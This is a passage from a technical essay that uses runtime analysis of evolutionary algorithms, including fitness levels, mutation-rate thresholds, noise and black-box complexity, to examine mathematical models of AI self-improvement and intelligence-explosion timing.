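For a gap of three at the same string length, the older bound of n^(k−1) is the lowest of the three for crossover. The newer bounds are better only for wider gaps or longer strings. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) improved the bounds for a different algorithm when the gap widens as the strings get longer. That algorithm makes several mutants and crosses the best one with its parent to repair harmful changes. In AI research, crossover would mean combining the work of groups that had solved different parts of a problem. This would require that the groups had not all adopted the same approach.

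A search can also give up elitism and accept worse strings for a while, as a laboratory might keep building on a weaker model in the hope of a later gain. This has no proven advantage in the Jump_k results that Doerr and colleagues review. For a broad class of such algorithms, the upper bound on runtime is still of order (n/c)ᵏ at mutation rate c/n. Accepting worse strings also risks losing good ones. *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020) gives conditions under which non-elitist algorithms take exponential time. At rate 1/n, only about 1/e of children are exact copies of their parents. If even the best strings have fewer than e (about 2.7) children each on average, the population loses them faster than it copies them.

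Some gaps exist only because the search evaluates a change too early. Kötzing and Sander give an example in which each yes-or-no choice has a numerical setting that must suit it, and the aim is to minimize the total penalty. In one case, switching a choice raises its penalty from 0.5 to 1, and the penalty falls to 0 only after the search also adjusts the setting. An algorithm that evaluates both changes in a single step can take exponential time once its numerical steps have become small. If it adjusts the settings before evaluating each switch, the time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. AI researchers would face the same difficulty if a new model design scored worse than the old one until they retuned its training settings.

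### When a higher mutation rate is disastrous

On a monotone function, changing any zero to a one raises the score, whatever the other bits are, so there are no gaps or traps. An algorithm that flips exactly one random bit per step finds the optimum in O(n log n) evaluations. Doerr, Jansen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimizing Monotone Functions Can Be Difficult*, proved that the (1+1) EA with mutation rate c/n is about as fast for every constant c below 1. For c above 33, however, they constructed a monotone function on which it almost always needs exponential time. They had not seen a constant-factor change in the mutation rate have such a large effect before.

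The same group later lowered the figure from 33 to 16. Lengler and Steger lowered it to 2.2, and *A General Dichotomy of Evolutionary Algorithms on Monotone Functions* (Lengler, 2018) lowered it to about 2.13. The point at which monotone functions first become hard is still unknown. *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi, 2026) reports that the fast range extends slightly beyond c = 1.

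The hard functions, called HotTopic, work as follows:

1. At each stage, a random subset of the bits, the "hot topic", has far more weight than the rest.
2. The search accepts almost any step that fixes a hot bit, even if the step spoils several other bits. At a high mutation rate, many steps do.
3. Once most of the hot bits are correct, a new random subset becomes the hot topic. It includes bits that the search spoiled while they had little weight.

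The score never falls, but the number of correct bits stops rising. In Lengler's simulation with 10,000 bits, the search had 99.98% of them right after 200,000 steps at c = 0.9. At c = 4, it had about 85% right after 100,000 steps and no more after 500,000. He comments that the effect is "not merely a pessimistic allegory on scientific progress". AI development would follow this pattern if developers pursued one benchmark after another with changes large enough to damage abilities that the current benchmark did not measure.

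Heavy-tailed mutation, which helps with gaps, does badly here. Close to the optimum, most successful steps are large, and large steps also spoil many low-weight bits. Lengler proved that no power law with β between 1 and 2 is fast on all HotTopic functions, and the gap experiments used β = 1.5. Whether a search should take occasional large steps therefore depends on the kind of problem.

Crossover works on both. With a large enough population, it makes HotTopic easy at any constant mutation rate, although Hasebe and colleagues limit this result to searches that start close enough to the optimum.

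### When a larger population hurts

A population can preserve diversity for crossover, but without crossover it often slows the search. The (μ+1) EA keeps μ strings, mutates a random one, and discards the worst. On OneMax it takes O(μn + n log n) evaluations. *Improved Runtime Bound for the (μ+1)-EA on BinVal* (Belder, Lengler and Ravi, 2026) proves a bound of O(μ·log μ·n·log n) on BinVal; the previous bound grew with μ⁵. On functions with a single peak, *Average Drift Analysis and Population Scalability* (2013) shows that the population version takes longer than the (1+1) EA if all its members start from the same string. Mutating the fittest string is the best strategy on these functions, and a population spends many of its evaluations mutating others.

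Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, study a model in which each mutation changes a candidate's quality by a normally distributed amount with mean −δ and standard deviation 1. This distribution is the same at every quality level, so improvements never become harder or easier to find. The model has no bit strings and no optimum. Esteban Real suggested it to them from his experience with machine-learning applications. In tasks such as tuning training settings, every evaluation is a costly training run, and people stop long before they reach an optimum.

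With a single candidate, if the average change lowers quality by δ standard deviations, the search gains an average of φ(δ) − δ·Φ⁺(δ) standard deviations per evaluation. Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁺(δ) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds δ. Gaining one standard deviation of quality takes about 118 evaluations when δ is 2 and about 2,600 when δ is 3.

Keeping μ candidates multiplies the rate of progress by roughly (log μ)/μ, as long as μ is at most e^δ. The analysis and experiments both suggest that keeping a single candidate is best when scores are exact. In AI research, the candidates would be rival designs developed at the same time. If the model applied and the tests were reliable, spreading experiments over several designs would reduce progress per experiment.

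On other problems, a larger population can shorten or lengthen the runtime by far more. Belder and colleagues cite functions on which increasing μ by a constant factor cuts the runtime from exponential to polynomial. They also cite monotone functions on which a larger population makes the runtime grow faster than any fixed power of n.

### Noisy scores

When Lengler and Ravi added noise to the scores in their experiments, using more than one candidate worked better. They have no proof for that case, but other researchers have studied noise on the standard test problems. In one common model, the algorithm sometimes scores a slightly altered copy of the string instead of the original.

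Most of this theory assumes that the algorithm re-evaluates its current string at every comparison, so that one wrong score cannot do lasting damage. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) summarizes the results for the (1+1) EA. Its runtime stays polynomial only if noise affects at most order (log n)/n of the evaluations on OneMax, or order (log n)/n² on LeadingOnes. For 100 bits, ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 5% and 0.05%.

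LeadingOnes is so sensitive to noise because one wrong bit near the start of the string removes most of the score. If noise gives the current string a low score, a much worse child can replace it. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) uses such setbacks to prove that the runtime is exponential at higher noise rates.

Antipov and Doerr found that the repeated tests were causing the difficulty. If the algorithm keeps each string's first score, it solves LeadingOnes in order n² evaluations even when noise affects a constant fraction of them. For mutation and noise that each change a single bit, with noise probability q, the bound is

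(1 + q)·n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q)).

At 100 bits, this gives about 13,600 evaluations with 10% noise and 60,000 with 50% noise. An undeserved high score blocks the search only until mutation produces a string that really is that good. If strings are tested repeatedly, a good string can get an undeserved low score at every step.

Retesting is still useful when every score contains random error and the searcher has to tell a real gain from luck. This takes about σ²/Δ² tests, where σ is the typical size of the error and Δ is the size of the gain. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) applies this rule from statistics to elitist search with adaptive generative models. A gain one tenth the size of the typical error takes about 100 tests to confirm, and halving the gain raises the number to about 400. The equivalent in AI research would be benchmark results that vary from one training run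 to the next, and smaller improvements would then take more runs to confirm.

### Goals that change

Hasebe and colleagues review an early result on a version of OneMax in which the target string changes during the search. The (1+1) EA finds the target in polynomial time if the target changes by at most order (log n)/n bits per step on average, which is far less than one bit per step for long strings. If the target changes faster, the runtime grows faster than any fixed power of n.

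Their own theorems concern a milder kind of change, in which the all-ones string stays the best and only the weights of the bits vary. In Dynamic Binary Value, every step assigns the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on to the bits in a new random order. The algorithm compares parent and child by the current weights, so it can accept a child that it would have rejected a step earlier. The search is therefore not elitist over the whole run.

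A short calculation shows when this search fails. Suppose only a few bits are wrong, and a mutation flips j bits, exactly one of which was wrong. The algorithm accepts the child if the repaired bit has the largest weight of the j, which has a chance of 1/j. The step then repairs one bit and spoils j − 1, a net gain of 2 − j. Averaged over all mutations at rate c/n, with s wrong bits left, the expected progress per step is about

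(s/n)·(2 − c − 2e^(−c)).

This is positive for c below about 1.59 and negative above it. Hasebe and colleagues proved that the expected runtime changes from O(n log n) to exponential at this threshold. An earlier proof of the threshold contained a mistake and covered only searches that started close to the optimum.

They also calculated where the search gets stuck above the threshold. The fraction of wrong bits quickly falls to about (2 − c − 2e^(−c))/(2 − 2c − 2e^(−c)), but getting much below that takes exponential time. At c = 2 the search stalls with about 88% of the bits correct, and at c = 3 with about 73%. This explains earlier experiments in which the algorithm stayed below 80% at c = 3 even after 1,000n steps. If each step instead draws the weights independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the threshold rises to about 2.77, because a single bit less often outweighs all the others.

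*Self-adjusting Population Sizes for the (1,λ)-EA on Monotone Functions* (2022) derives from earlier work that, for c below 1, the search has a runtime of O(n log n) even if the function changes at every step in response to the current string, provided it always remains monotone. AI research would have a goal of this kind if its priorities kept changing while its underlying aims stayed the same. By this analogy, progress could stall at a fixed distance from those aims while every accepted change still looked like an improvement, and smaller changes could allow progress to resume.

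## What changes when each improvement speeds up the next search?

In Good's loop, the searcher improves during the search, by running each experiment faster or by proposing changes that succeed more often. A small extension of the fitness-level method covers both effects. The extension and its use for AI progress are inferences from the method's proof, combined with assumptions about AI research that the proof does not establish. Neither comes from the runtime papers. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a nearly identical sum using the mathematics of random births instead of fitness levels.

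### Adding a clock to the level sum

Let τ_k be an upper limit on the average time that one evaluation takes on level k, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The search makes at most 1/p_k evaluations on that level on average, so its stay lasts at most τ_k/p_k on average. An elitist search never returns to a level it has left. If it runs its evaluations one at a time, then

expected calendar time ≤ τ_1/p_1 + τ_2/p_2 + … + τ_(m−1)/p_(m−1).

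The bound depends on the time per evaluation, τ_k, and the chance of success, p_k, only through the ratio τ_k/p_k, so halving τ_k lowers the bound by the same amount as doubling p_k.

On OneMax with 100 bits, the bound was 1,410 evaluations, most of them spent on the last few bits. Suppose that the time per evaluation is proportional to the number of zeros left, so that the search runs 100 times as fast at 99 ones as at none. With k ones, the expected wait for an improvement is at most e·n/(n − k) evaluations, and each evaluation takes (n − k)/n of the original time. The product is e on every level because the speed grows exactly as fast as the difficulty. The search therefore advances at a steady pace and takes at most 272 of the original evaluation times in total.

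This sum has only 100 terms, so it is finite however slow the search is. Faster evaluations can shorten such a run but cannot make it explosive in the strict mathematical sense, which requires the search to climb infinitely many levels in a finite time.

### Endless levels in a finite time

Suppose that each new level multiplies the chance of success by a and the time per evaluation by b, with a and b both below 1. Each wait is then b/a times the one before. If b is smaller than a, the total wait over infinitely many levels is finite and equals the first wait divided by 1 − b/a. Otherwise the total is infinite.

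For example, suppose each improvement makes the next one 10% less likely per evaluation, so a = 0.9. If each improvement also cuts the time per evaluation by 20%, each wait is 0.89 times as long as the last, and the endless series takes only nine times as long as the first level. If it cuts the time by only 5%, each wait is 1.06 times as long as the last and the total grows without limit, even though the searcher still gets faster at every level.

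The condition is stricter if difficulty and speed change as powers of k. If p_k falls in proportion to 1/k^u and τ_k in proportion to 1/k^v, the waits are proportional to 1/k^(v−u), and their sum is finite only if v − u is greater than 1. If v − u is 2, infinitely many levels take 1.64 times as long as the first. If v − u is exactly 1, the kth wait is 1/k of the first. The search then keeps speeding up, but the total time still grows without limit, reaching ten times the first wait only after 12,367 levels.

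If the sum is finite, so is the expected time, but an infinite sum doesn't imply an infinite expected time, because the search might skip most of the levels. If the search climbs one level at a time and each τ_k/p_k is the exact average wait, the sum is the exact expected time. Li and colleagues prove a sharper result for exponentially distributed waits, which closely approximate the number of evaluations until a rare success. With probability 1, such a process climbs all the levels in a finite time if the sum of average waits is finite, and never does if the sum is infinite.

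### From the growth equation to r

Writers on takeoff usually derive a similar condition from economics. Let A measure the quality of AI software and R the research effort going into it. The standard equation is

rate of change of A = c · R^λ · A^(1−β),

where c is a constant. Ord traces it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. The duplication exponent λ measures the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1 there is no duplication, and if λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 41% more progress. The difficulty exponent β measures fishing-out. If β were 0, a fixed effort would always produce the same percentage growth. With β above 0, the percentage growth falls as A rises.

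Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling A lets twice as many copies run at once, so R is proportional to A. The rate of change of A is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

We can turn this into a level sum by counting each 10% gain in A as one level. Each gain adds 10% to research effort, so a given amount of work takes 1.1^(−λ) times as long as before. The next 10% gain requires 1.1^β times as much work as the last. In the earlier notation, b is 1.1^(−λ) and a is 1.1^(−β), so each wait is 1.1^(β−λ) times the previous one. The endless series of waits has a finite sum if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1. Levels of 1% or 50% give the same condition.

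Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions agree when λ is 1. In that case A^β grows in proportion to cumulative effort, so doubling the effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings.

In the same report's example, the first doubling of software takes two months, and each doubling also doubles the research effort. If every further doubling requires three times as much work as the last, r is about 0.63 and the next two doublings take 3 and 4.5 months. If it requires only 1.5 times as much, r is about 1.71, the next two take 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total.

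All of this depends on research effort rising in proportion to A. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" because the model adds more copies of an AI system without making them smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. The paper therefore models efficiency and capability separately.

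A laboratory might also assign a shrinking share of its AI labor to research as that labor grows. Li and colleagues show that this prevents an explosion if the share falls fast enough, while a constant share only delays it. By their formula, with r = 1.25, growth is only exponential if the share falls to 63% of its starting value by the time A has grown tenfold, and to 25% by the time A has grown a thousandfold.

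### The threshold over a finite range

The condition on r determines whether unlimited improvement would take a finite or infinite total time, but a takeoff forecast concerns a finite gain. With λ = 1, each 10% gain takes 1.9% less time than the one before if r = 1.25, and 2.4% more if r = 0.8. The table shows the total time as a multiple of the time for the first 10% gain.

| Gain in A | Number of 10% steps | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
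|---|---|---|---|---|
| About tenfold | 24 | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| About a thousandfold | 72 | 40 | 72 | 189 |
| About a millionfold | 145 | 50 | 145 | 1,271 |
| Unlimited | endless | 53 | infinite | infinite |

If the first step takes a week, a tenfold gain takes 19 weeks with r = 1.25 and 32 weeks with r = 0.8. Society would have little time to react in either case. The difference becomes large only for much bigger gains. A millionfold gain would take just under a year with r = 1.25 and 24 years with r = 0.8.

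For small gains, the starting speed can matter more than r. A process with r = 0.8 whose first step takes one week achieves a tenfold gain in 32 weeks, while a process with r = 1.25 whose first step takes two weeks takes 39 weeks.

Forethought similarly argues that progress can be fast before it fizzles out. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves roughly thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes about 37% less time than the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

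The table also assumes that r stays constant over a range no one has observed. If progress saturates at some level of A, the later waits stop shrinking, and the sum of infinitely many waits is infinite, whatever r was at the start.

### How much the date depends on luck

The sums above give average times, and a run of unusually short or long waits can move the date of the explosion considerably. Li and colleagues calculate the size of this effect in a model where improvements arrive at random, at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β), and each one multiplies A by some factor. With randomness, the threshold is still r = 1, but the explosion can happen at any point in a range of dates.

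For illustration, they set λ − β to 0.39 and assume that each improvement doubles A and that the first takes 4.5 months on average. Each average wait is then 76% of the previous one. Nine doublings take 17.3 months on average, and the endless series takes 19, with the central 90% of outcomes between about 10 and 32 months. The range is this wide because the first few waits make up most of the total.

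At every stage, the remaining time has a standard deviation equal to 37% of its average, even for someone who knows all the parameters exactly. As the process advances, the uncertainty measured in months shrinks only in proportion to the expected time left. Smaller improvements would make the date more predictable, because the random variation in many short waits tends to average out.

Not knowing r adds much more uncertainty. With λ = 1, the endless series takes 53 times as long as the first 10% gain if r = 1.25, but about 1,060 times as long if r = 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that if values of r arbitrarily close to the threshold are plausible, the expected time to an explosion is infinite, even for a forecaster who is certain that r exceeds 1.

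### Faster than exponential, but not singular

The growth equation assumes that the rate of progress is a power of A. Ord replaces the power with a general function f, so that the rate of change of A is f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time to climb from A_0 to a higher level A_1 is

∫ (1/f(A)) dA, from A_0 to A_1.

This is the level sum with infinitely thin levels. Growth is singular if f is always positive and the integral stays finite however high A_1 is. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for λ/β. The two numbers differ, but each exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.)

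Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. When f is a power of A, all super-exponential growth is also singular, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that this need not hold for other functions. His main counterexample is f(A) = A·log A, where the percentage growth rate, log A, rises forever but A is finite at all times. A takes the same time to go from 10 to 100, from 100 to 10,000, and from 10,000 to 100 million.

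Adding up the waits at each level gives the same result. If each 10% gain counts as a level, the wait at level k shrinks roughly as 1/k when A grows at a rate of A·log A. The total wait is then infinite, though any steeper power law would make it finite. At a rate of A·(log A)², the wait shrinks roughly as 1/k², so the total is finite and A becomes infinite in finite time.

Ord thinks A·log A could describe a population of AI researchers in which each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from each other's work. He concedes that this middle zone is narrow in a continuous model. Even a small increase in difficulty or duplication could push growth out of it.

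### The time for one trip round the loop

The middle zone becomes much wider if progress comes in separate generations. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute, and in a continuous equation this takes no time at all. Ord lets the nth trip round the loop take a generation time T_n and add an amount ΔA_n to A. He proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

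1. The sum of all the generation times is finite.
2. The sum of all the gains is infinite.

Without the first condition, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite then. Without the second, A never exceeds some ceiling. If both hold, infinitely many trips finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before that date.

Neither condition can make up for the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time falls as 1/n and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, because the generation times add up to infinity. In another, the generation time falls as 1/n^1.01 and there is a singularity, even though the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

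That classification is a poor guide to speed. For any practical purpose, the first process is the explosive one, even though it has no singularity. If A starts at 1, the first process reaches 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 2.1 times the length of its first generation. The second process gains about 2 in its first four generations and needs more than 12,000 generations to gain 10. It reaches its singularity after about 100 times the length of its first generation.

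An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff satisfies both of Ord's conditions. If AI researchers double computing speed in two years and then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This requires generation times to shrink toward zero, which Ord considers very unlikely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly unless the model itself changes.

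If each generation takes some minimum time, growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each generation gains. The level sum is limited in the same way. A search needs at least one evaluation to leave each level, so if evaluations have a minimum duration, the total time over infinitely many levels is infinite even if every attempt succeeds.

Growth can still be very fast when AI software contributes to research only after a fixed delay. Li and colleagues analyze a version of the growth equation with such a delay. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, there is no singularity, but in the long run the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. In that time, a millionfold gain would become a trillionfold gain.

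*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also includes a delay. Its central quantity is a reproduction number, which compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder further improvements become to find. When this number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. More researchers or computing power can speed up this growth, but in one cycle the effect can multiply by at most the reproduction number. With a six-month cycle and a reproduction number of 1.5, it could grow by at most 50% every six months.

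In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 as research nears the limits of the current approach. His simulations also show that AI can speed up research substantially without reaching the threshold. Without feedback from AI to research, his simulated system takes 72 years to get from one illustrative level of capability to another. It takes 53 years with feedback too weak to amplify itself, and about five months with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose these settings to compare mechanisms, not to forecast dates.

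Ord expects something like the following if generation times have a minimum and each generation brings a constant percentage gain:

1. Human research drives exponential growth.
2. AI does more of the work, generation times fall, and growth becomes super-exponential.
3. Generation times stop falling, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. A approaches a ceiling and growth slows.

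He stresses that progress could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### What measurements cannot settle

Whether an infinite series of waits has a finite total does not depend on the early waits, so doubling or halving the first thousand would not change the answer. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range cannot prove or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about what happens beyond that range. For example, suppose A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but not singular. *What Improves, Who Drives It* likewise warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

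Detecting acceleration can take a long time, even for an observer who sees every improvement arrive and knows the initial rate. Li and colleagues consider such an observer, who only has to decide whether the rate is constant or rises by a known percentage with each improvement. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the observer needs about 3.19/ℓ^(2/3) improvements, where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the rate per improvement. In the example with r = 1.25 and λ = 1, where each improvement is a 10% gain, ℓ is about 0.019, so the observer would need about 45 improvements. By then, A would have grown roughly seventyfold, and about 42% of the expected time to the singularity would remain.

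Whether growth counts as super-exponential can also depend on the scale a forecaster uses to measure progress, much as drift analysis depends on the choice of distance. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the best program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Singular growth depends less on the scale used to measure it. If A grows without limit by a certain date, so does log A, and Ord extends this to any two measures that always grow without limit together. Similarly, relabeling the levels does not change how long the search spends at each one.

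Other pairs of measures do not behave this way. In Ord's example, a system's average working time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, while its accuracy only reaches 100%. He compares this to the singularity that early descriptions of black holes placed at the event horizon. Physicists later found that this singularity was an effect of the coordinates. Ord has the same concern about the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes with 50% probability. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test but could still lack abilities that the test does not cover.

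### Acceleration in the drift theorems

Ord's integral of 1/f(A) has the same form as the integral of 1/h(s) in the variable drift theorem. The case of A·log A also has a counterpart. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* reports that if the drift at distance s is of order s·log s instead of s, the time falls from order log s₀ to order log log s₀, where s₀ is the starting distance.

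In Ord's continuous model, A follows a fixed curve, so the integral gives the exact time for any positive f. The variable drift theorem covers random processes for which we know only the average progress, and it requires that this progress not rise near the goal. Lengler's proof shows why this condition is needed. The proof replaces the distance s with g(s), the time remaining as estimated by the integral, and shows that g falls by at least 1 per step on average. This works because g rises more and more slowly as s grows. If progress speeds up near the goal, g rises more and more steeply instead, and the key inequality in the proof reverses.

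*Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019) notes that if the inequality is reversed, an analogous proof would bound the expected time from below. By analogy, a forecaster who assumed accelerating progress and knew an upper limit on its average speed at each distance from the goal could derive a minimum expected time to reach it, but not a maximum.

*Multiplicative Up-Drift* (Doerr and Kötzing, 2019) contains the closest proven result on progress that speeds up. It studies a quantity that starts at 1 and grows on average by a factor of at least 1 + δ per step until it reaches a target n. If the quantity grows by exactly 10% every step, it reaches 1,000 after 73 steps. But with the same average growth, it can take much longer. Suppose it stays at 1 except for a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per step of jumping straight to 1,000. Its average growth is still 10% per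 step, but it takes 9,990 steps on average to reach 1,000.

Doerr and Kötzing rule out such cases by requiring growth to come from many small independent chances. The next value must be at least as favorable as a binomial random number (the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials) whose average is 1 + δ times the current value. The quantity must also never fall to zero. If these conditions hold and δ is at most 1, the expected time is of order (log n)/δ.

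The theorem was developed to describe how a good solution spreads through a population. The more copies there are, the more new copies the algorithm makes. While copies are few, chance matters more than the average trend, and this early phase adds a large term to the bound on the time. For 10% growth and a target of 1,000 or more, that term alone is at least 164,000 steps, so the theorem is useful only for showing how the time grows for very large targets.

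The theorem has two limits as a model of takeoff. First, it concerns the spread of existing solutions, so the AI counterpart would be a growing number of copies of one system, not a series of better systems. Second, it guarantees only exponential growth, a constant percentage per step, which corresponds to r = 1. A process with r above 1 could also meet the theorem's conditions, but the guarantee would be no stronger.

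### A search in which the solution is the searcher

None of these theorems models a system that searches for its own improvements. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) does. Its search space is a finite set of programs, and each program proposes other programs according to its own fixed probabilities. At each step the current program proposes a candidate. If the candidate scores better, it replaces the current program and makes the next proposal.

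This is an elitist search. It satisfies He and Zhou's assumption that the probability of moving from one state to another never changes, because the searcher, which changes during the run, is part of the state. Runtime theorems that count evaluations can therefore still apply to a process that improves itself.

Wang's score measures how good a program is at finding better programs. It is the expected number of steps from that program to the best one, so lower is better. In an example with four programs, one proposes the best program 75% of the time and scores 1.33. Another proposes all four with equal probability and scores 2.67. A third, which scores 3.06, never proposes the best program, but 58% of the time it proposes the program that scores 1.33.

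Wang tested the method in simulations with up to 2^20 (about a million) programs. The first program proposed all the others with equal probability, and each of the rest proposed only 10 to 100 programs, chosen at random. The expected number of steps from the first program to the best one grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, and a linear fit explained 98% of the variation. Proposing programs at random until the best one appeared would take about a million steps on average. In 100 runs with the largest set, the search always found the best program.

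The search is probably this fast because the random proposals create short routes through the set. A typical program proposes about 55 others, so three or four proposals in a row can lead almost anywhere among a million programs. The score then shows which proposals lead toward the best program.

Wang acknowledges that computing the score takes longer than trying every program. The method starts from the best program and works backward through the proposal probabilities of all the others. Each program has about 55 possible proposals, so the method has to process nearly 60 million of them to guide the search, while testing every program would take about a million evaluations.

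Kötzing's perfect distance measure, the expected remaining time, has the same flaw. The simulations therefore show that self-improvement can be very fast if the searcher can identify which programs will lead to better ones, but not that any test can do this with a feasible amount of computation.

Wang suggests judging each program by how well it performs on design tasks with measurable results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), uses another substitute. It estimates an agent's potential for self-improvement from the performance of its descendants. Such estimates can be noisy or biased, and Wang leaves open how the search would behave with such a score.

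## How far can better methods or more parallel agents lower the bound?

The runtimes so far belong to particular algorithms, mostly the (1+1) EA. A search that improves itself would not keep one method for long, so a limit on its speed has to hold for every method it might adopt. Theorists state such limits as black-box complexity: the fewest evaluations that the best possible algorithm of a stated class needs on the hardest problem in a stated set. In symbols it is

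min over algorithms A of (max over functions f of E[T(A, f)]),

where E[T(A, f)] is the expected runtime of A on f.

The set must contain more than one function, because an algorithm that tests the string of all ones solves ordinary OneMax in a single evaluation. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Carola Doerr, 2018) therefore uses a version with a hidden target string and scores each candidate by the number of positions where it matches the target. The (1+1) EA treats zeros and ones alike, so its runtime is the same for every target.

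The widest class, called unrestricted, allows an algorithm to choose each new string by any rule, using everything it has seen so far. A program that rewrote its own search rules after every result would therefore belong to this class, and any lower bound for the class would apply to it. The bound covers only the number of tests, so a self-improving system could still shorten its generation time by making each test faster.

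### The best method on OneMax

Even an unrestricted algorithm needs at least roughly n/log₂ n evaluations to solve OneMax, or about 15 for 100 bits. The target contains n unknown bits, and each evaluation returns one of n + 1 possible scores, which provides at most log₂(n + 1) bits of information.

A very simple strategy comes within a factor of two of this limit. The algorithm scores random strings, works out the target from their scores, and then tests it. In the 1960s Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied an equivalent puzzle about weighing coins and showed that the scores of on the order of n/log n random strings almost always determine the target. Later researchers lowered the number of strings to about 2n/log₂ n, or 30 for 100 bits. The remaining factor of two arises because nearly all random strings score close to n/2, so each score gives only about half as much information as it could.

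The (1+1) EA needs about 1,070 evaluations for the same task. Most of this difference comes from how it makes new strings. It belongs to the unary unbiased class, which Lehre and Carsten Witt introduced in 2010. "Unary" means that each new string comes from one earlier string, and "unbiased" means that the algorithm favors no bit position and neither bit value. Every such algorithm repeats three steps:

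1. Choose any string tested so far.
2. Choose a number r, by any rule that uses the scores seen so far.
3. Flip r bits of the string, at positions picked at random.

The class includes simulated annealing and all the mutation-only algorithms discussed earlier, with unlimited memory. It excludes crossover.

On any function with a single optimum, every algorithm in this class needs at least order n log n evaluations. This holds even if the algorithm's designer knows where the optimum is, because the algorithm cannot target particular bits. When s bits are still wrong, flipping one random bit corrects one of them with probability s/n, so the expected waits between corrections add up to about n ln n evaluations.

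| Methods allowed on OneMax | Evaluations for n bits | For 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1) EA | e·n·ln n | 1,070 |
| Flipping exactly one random bit per step | n·ln n | 449 |
| Best unary unbiased algorithm | n·ln n − 0.26·n | 434 |
| An algorithm that uses two earlier strings | 2n | 200 |
| Any algorithm | between n/log₂ n and 2n/log₂ n | 15 to 30 |

The formulas leave out lower-order terms. At 100 bits, the best possible unary unbiased algorithm is about 2.5 times as fast as the (1+1) EA. An algorithm outside that class can be at least 35 times as fast as the (1+1) EA, and its advantage grows with the number of bits.

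The two-string algorithm starts with a random string and its exact opposite. At each step it picks one of the two at random, flips one bit at a position where they differ, and keeps the change if the score rises. Exactly one of the strings is right at each position where they differ, so each step succeeds with probability 1/2. Positions where the strings agree are already correct, and the algorithm leaves them alone, so the pair records what the search has learned.

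An algorithm can also need fewer evaluations if it uses more of the information in each score. BinVal scores are large binary numbers that contain far more information than "better" or "worse". When the target and the order of the bits are hidden, an unrestricted algorithm needs at most 9 evaluations for 100 bits, while one that sees only how the tested strings rank needs more than 99. By analogy, an AI system that learned from the detailed results of an experiment could need far fewer experiments than one that only checked whether the overall score had risen.

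### Tuning and knowledge on LeadingOnes

Adjusting the mutation rate is a simple form of self-improvement. On LeadingOnes, however, even the best adaptive rate saves the (1+1) EA only about a fifth of its time. The reason follows from a formula by Doerr and Kötzing. If each bit flips with probability p, the expected runtime is

½ · Σ 1/((1 − p)ⁱ · p), summed over i from 0 to n − 1,

where i is the number of leading ones. Each term is the wait for the next improvement, and the ½ is there because the search skips half of the levels.

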